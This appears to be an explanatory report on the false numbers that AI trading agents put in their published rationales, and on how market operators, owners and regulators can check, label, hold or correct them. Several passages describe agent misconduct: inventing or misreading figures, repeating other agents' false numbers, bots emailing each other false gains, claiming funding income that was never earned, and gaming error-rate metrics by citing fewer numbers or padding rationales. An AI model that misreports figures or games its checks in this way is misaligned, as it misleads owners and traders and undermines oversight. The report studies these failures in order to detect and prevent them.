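The harness's own checker can't measure how many false numbers remain, because every rationale that gets through has already passed it. People need to label a random sample of the final texts without seeing the checker's results, looking especially for wrong fields and false comparisons. If they find no false numbers in *n* independent rationales, the true rate is probably below about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 rationales.

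The operator should also set limits on evasion before the test starts. For example, agents might have to use "no figure available" in at least 95% of cases where a value they need is missing, and in no more than 2% of cases where it is present. The average number of checkable claims per rationale also shouldn't fall sharply, because that may mean the agents are passing by making fewer claims.

Finally, the operator should run the old harness twice to see how much its orders vary by chance, then compare them with the new harness's orders. Profit is a poor measure for this comparison. Barton and colleagues found that even identical prompts produced results about 3,500 dollars apart.

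## What a market operator can require and publish

When agents can read each other's rationales, a false number from one of them can lead the others to trade. An owner usually sees only their own agent, but a market operator can see every agent's data, text and fills. The operator can therefore trace a number from agent to agent, decide what appears in public and stop an order before it reaches the market.

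### A chain of three agents

In an invented market, agents publish their rationales as they trade. Company C's trading volume is 1.4 times its daily average.

- At 10:00, agent 1 misreads its data, writes "C's volume is 4 times its average" and buys 1,000 dollars' worth of shares.
- At 10:05, agent 2, which has no volume data of its own, reads that rationale. It writes "C is trading at 4 times its usual volume", without naming its source, and buys 2,000 dollars' worth.
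- At 10:10, agent 3 reads both rationales, writes "Two agents report volume at 4 times the average" and buys 5,000 dollars' worth.

Agents 2 and 3 spent 7,000 of the 8,000 dollars, though neither misread any data. If few people trade the share, the purchases may push up its price and volume, and agent 1's next snapshot will then seem to support that agent's mistake.

Agent 3 counted a copy as a second source. Suppose high volume is as likely as not, and an agent reports it 90% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. One report makes high volume 90% likely. Two independent reports would make it much more likely:

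0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 98.8%

If the second report is a copy, the probability stays at 90%. Agent 3 would estimate a 1.2% chance of being wrong when the actual chance was 10%.

Agent 3's sentence is also literally true, since two agents did report the number. A checker that accepted anything in the prompt as evidence would pass it. The operator should therefore trace each market figure to the platform's own data and label other agents' text so that nobody mistakes it for data.

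### Telling spread from herding

Agents can also buy the same thing at the same time without reading each other. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of DX Terminal Pro's 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour, with 441 purchases in the busiest minute. The agents all ran on the same model and traded in the same market, so they may have reacted the same way. Barton and colleagues call the agents' behaviour "strongly social" but don't show that any agent bought because of another's rationale.

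An operator's logs can help distinguish herding from the spread of a false number. In herding, each agent's numbers match its own snapshot. When a false number spreads, it appears first in another agent's text, and the snapshot of the agent that repeats it either lacks the number or contradicts it. Unusual mistakes are the easiest to trace, much as identical wrong answers on an exam suggest copying. But a faulty data feed can give every agent the same false number at once, so the operator has to check the snapshots before concluding that agents copied.

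To measure how much the rationales affect trading, the operator could hide them from a random half of the agents and compare what the two halves buy. This would probably understate the effect, because agents that can't read the rationales still see prices that the other half has moved.

The audits of AStockArena, FIDES-Live and DXRG's platforms didn't track whether false numbers spread from one agent to another, so they can't show whether this is common. Xia and colleagues list "hallucination cascades" among the field's unsolved problems. The web summary *Autonomous Agent Strategies Drive Outperformance* describes two trading bots that emailed each other false gains, including one of 3.1%. A web summary is weak evidence that the emails were sent, and the emails alone wouldn't establish that either bot traded on the other's false numbers.

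### A claimed return of 5,860% in two days

People can also act on false numbers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, a post on X with 4.7 million views claimed a 5,860% return in two days on Polymarket, where people bet on the outcomes of events. Another account, run by an AI agent, later debunked the story, calling the claims impossible. The newspaper doesn't name a model behind the claimed return or say whether a person or an agent wrote the post.

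The claimed return of 5,860%, which would turn $100 into $5,960, is possible on Polymarket. A contract there pays one dollar if the event happens, so a winning bet at 1.7 cents would return about as much. A full list of the account's deposits and fills would settle whether the claim is true, unlike a dashboard screenshot, which the Los Angeles Times notes is harder to debunk than a brokerage statement.

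Even a genuine return can mislead if the owner chose which account to show. Suppose someone opens 64 accounts with equal balances and, in each one, stakes the whole balance on six fair, even-money bets in a row. On average, one account will win all six bets and return 6,300%, while the other 63 will lose everything. Publishing the winning account's fills would prove its return, but the owner would have made no money overall.

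The CFTC, the US futures regulator, had already warned about such claims in *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines* (2024), which described fraudsters who promised returns of "tens of thousands of percent" or a 100% win rate.

### Returns and rankings from fills

An operator can prevent some false performance claims by calculating every published return from fills, as DXRG does in its research. DXRG doesn't accept agents' reported profits as evidence, and an agent's text can never justify adopting a change under test. In a ranking with the same rule, the DXAP agents that claimed funding income would have gained nothing from those claims.

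Fills alone aren't quite enough to calculate an agent's profit. The calculation also has to include actual funding payments, and it has to exclude deposits so that an owner can't raise the agent's apparent profit by adding money. It needs to value open positions too, because otherwise an agent could improve its rank by selling its winners and keeping its losers. Barton and colleagues warn that counting only closed positions leaves out half of all positions.

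Fees can distort comparisons between periods. DXAP's fee went from 0.045% of each trade to 0.145% and then to 0.055%. At the 0.055% rate, its agents lost 217,000 dollars between 8 June and 26 July; they would have lost 148,000 dollars without fees.

Even an accurate ranking of agents may be a poor measure of their skill. When DXRG ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, one lost 88 dollars and another gained 21. Across the platform, an agent's rank in one period had almost no correlation with its rank in the next (0.018). An operator could publish returns with their uncertainty and leave out the ranks.

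Inactive agents should stay on the list. DXAP users had created between 500 and 599 agents, depending on how they are counted, but only 91 to 117 were active at any one time. A table of only active agents would have left out most of them, including agents whose owners gave up after losses.

### What outsiders could check in one company's record

A company that publishes its trades may still not give outsiders enough information to check its agents' explanations. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,627 closed positions from four agents run by their own company, Hygentra AI. The positions date from 12 February to 27 August 2026. Parts of the study describe them all as "paper positions", but 483, or 18.4%, involved real orders on Hyperliquid.

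The company says it has published the trade records, the analysis code and the Bitcoin prices behind its market comparisons. With those files, an outsider could check some of its claims:

| Claim | Could an outsider check it from the files? |
|---|---|
| The average trade gained 0.050% after fees | Yes, but only with the assumed fee and no funding costs |
| 97.5% of losses by value stayed within the declared stop-loss limits | Yes |
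| Agents kept to five open positions in 23 of 24 runs | Yes |
| The return on an account | No, because about 89% of rows lack the position's size |
| The file contains every trade | No, because only the company's internal records could show this |
| The numbers in the agents' explanations are true | No, because the explanations aren't in the trade records |

Naja and colleagues say that logged-in users will later get the models' explanations. Until then, the study can support claims about whether the agents followed their rules, but it gives no rate of false numbers.

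The missing position sizes matter because one of the study's figures is easy to misread as account growth. The returns on the best agent's 178 trades add up to 148.8 percentage points, but its account would have gained only about 15% if each position had used a tenth of the starting money, and about 1.5% if each had used a hundredth. Naja and colleagues warn against this misreading.

The average trade also gained only about 0.14% before the assumed fee of 0.09%, so another 0.05 percentage points of cost would eliminate the profit. Real funding payments or worse prices could add that much.

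The records let the company find and report problems that a headline return would not have shown. One run of the best-performing agent exceeded its position limit for 28 days. In August, a configuration change disabled the automatic exits for 13 days. Leaving out the 30 affected trades changes another agent's summed returns from a gain of 9.9 points to a loss of 4.7 points. Anyone outside the company who had the file could repeat both calculations.

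Public blockchain records can help verify the real orders if the company identifies its accounts. They can't confirm that an AI placed those orders because, as Naja and colleagues note, a wallet shows executed transactions but not what initiated them.

### Publishing the snapshot beside the rationale

If the operator publishes the snapshot with each rationale, anyone can look up the number. In the invented chain, agent 2 could have seen before buying that company C's volume was 1.4 times its average. Readers could also catch errors that the operator's checker missed.

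Publishing a snapshot may reveal the owner's cash, positions and private strategy. DXRG withholds its raw DXAP logs for privacy reasons. Other traders can also exploit a published open position. If they know that an agent will sell at a certain price, they may try to push the market there or sell first. The operator may also lack permission to republish licensed market data.

The operator could solve part of the problem by publishing the market data at once and holding back the account data until the position closes. To show that it hasn't changed the account data, it could publish a hash of that data at the time of the decision, adding a random string before hashing so that outsiders can't guess the contents. The public still couldn't verify claims about the account until the data was released, and some owners may never agree to release it.

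The operator can reveal less by checking each number against the private record and publishing only a label: "checked", "failed" (for any false number) or "unscorable". The label has to be in the data that other agents receive.

Readers then have to trust the operator, which may earn fees from the trades it is labelling. Outside auditors could reduce this problem by testing a random sample of labels against the private records. Readers may also take "checked" as approval of the trade, although an agent can report the RSI correctly and still make a bad trade. A clearer label, such as "number matches the record", would help.

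### Hold the order, hold the text, or correct it later

An operator that finds a false number can stop the order, stop only the public text, or let both through and publish a correction. In the invented chain, with a correction at 10:15, the results would be:

| Rule | Agent 1's order | Agents 2 and 3 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the order and the text | Doesn't reach the market | Never see the number | Some sound orders arrive late |
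| Send the order, hold the text | Goes through | Never see the number | Agent 1's owner pays for the mistake |
| Publish both, correct later | Goes through | Spend 7,000 dollars before the correction | The number spreads |

Holding the order protects the owner as well as other readers. A software lookup adds little delay, but if a human review takes ten minutes and agents decide every five, the order will be two decisions out of date when it reaches the market. A held order also falls behind orders from agents that cited no numbers, which gives agents a reason to stop citing numbers.

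A test by DXRG gives some idea of how many sound orders a screen might delay. A small model read orders after the agents had written them and flagged the riskiest 10%, about 640 positions. It caught 71 of the 205 positions that ended in liquidation, whereas a method based on 25 measured features caught 57. Nearly nine in ten of the flagged positions didn't end in liquidation. Barton and colleagues call the result provisional. The model screened for risk rather than false numbers, and a numeric check should be more precise.

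Holding only the text is a good default for markets in which speed matters. The order goes out on time, and other agents see the rationale once its numbers have passed the check. However, the owner's money is at risk before the check is finished, so the operator could also hold large orders and orders from accounts with a record of false numbers. As with checks inside a single agent, orders that reduce a position should still go through.

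The operator should publish whichever rule it chooses and record the time and reason for each hold. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether it delays some customers more than others.

### Error rates and agents that cite no numbers

Publishing error rates by agent would help owners choose between agents and tell readers whose numbers to doubt. A bare percentage, however, rewards an agent that says almost nothing. In an invented example, agent Y has the better rate:

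| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales | 400 | 400 |
| Rationales with no checkable number | 20 | 382 |
| Claims scored | 1,200 | 20 |
| False claims | 36 | 0 |
| Unscorable claims | 60 | 5 |
| False claims as a share of those scored | 3.0% | 0.0% |

With only 20 claims scored, agent Y's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Publishing the whole table lets readers see how little evidence there is.

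Requiring a number in every rationale would encourage agents to make numbers up, so it is safer for the operator to accept "no figure used" and publish how often each agent enters it. Owners can then decide whether they want an agent that rarely gives checkable reasons.

Agents can also lower their error rates by padding their rationales with correct figures. Suppose an agent writes 100 rationales with one indicator in each and gets 10 wrong, for an error rate of 10%. If it adds four correct account figures to every rationale, the rate drops to 2%, even though its indicators are no more accurate. Separate rates for prices, indicators, account figures and outside facts would reveal this. An owner could still escape a bad record by starting a new agent, so the operator should link agents with the same owner, at least in its private records.

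Owners need a way to contest a label, since the checker can be wrong. If the operator finds that it was, it should change the label and recalculate the agent's rate. If the agent was wrong, a correction should appear beside the original text, and the error should stay in the count. An agent that could rewrite old rationales might improve them after the trade's outcome was known.

A correction should also reach the agents that read the original rationale, which is possible only if the operator has recorded which rationales each agent received. The operator then needs to send those agents the corrected number and flag any memory notes that still contain the old one. This won't reverse trades the agents have already made. A dishonest owner could also dispute a label just to delay it, so the original label should stay visible during a dispute.

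### What regulators require

Licensed firms have the clearest duties. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) sets rules for US brokerage firms, and its *GenAI* recommends that they monitor prompts and outputs. This may include storing logs of both, recording the model version and having people check the outputs for errors. These practices would preserve much of the evidence needed to check a rationale.

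FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that its observations about agents create no new legal requirements. FINRA's existing rules still apply when a firm uses AI. The law firm Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms Use of GenAI* (2025) says that AI-generated output can count as a communication by the firm, which the firm then has to review and keep. A broker that shows its agent's rationales to customers should probably treat them like text written by an employee.

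In December 2025, FINRA warned that agents' complicated reasoning can make outcomes difficult to trace or explain, and it returned to the subject in January 2026. The law firm Sheppard Mullin concludes in *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) that financial institutions remain responsible for what their agents do, and notes that greater autonomy may make hallucinations more harmful. A crypto platform that isn't a FINRA member doesn't have to follow FINRA's rules.

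Laws against fraud and market manipulation apply to more than licensed firms. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 10b-5 bars anyone from making materially false statements in connection with buying or selling a security. A violation requires intent or recklessness, so an honest mistake isn't enough.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits people from spreading information that is likely to give a false signal about a financial instrument if they knew or ought to have known that the information was false. National regulators enforce the regulation, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates them. The United Kingdom kept the same prohibition in its own law, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces.

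It is much less clear how these laws apply when an autonomous agent invents the number. On 27 May 2026, the US broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect other companies' agents to their accounts (InvestmentNews, *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, 2026). If such an agent publishes a false number and trades on it, the customer, the agent's developer, the broker or several of them could be responsible.

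Eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC about agentic trading on 23 June. They asked it to clarify the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves, and whether existing securities laws are sufficient (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). They requested answers by 31 July. The blogger elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).

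Intent is likely to be a central problem in any case about a false number. A model's private reasoning is poor evidence of intent, and the model's owner may never have read the rationale. A court or regulator would probably have to ask what the people and companies involved knew or should have known. The operator's labels could matter, because an operator that had marked a number as "failed" and kept sending it to other agents would find it hard to claim that it didn't know.
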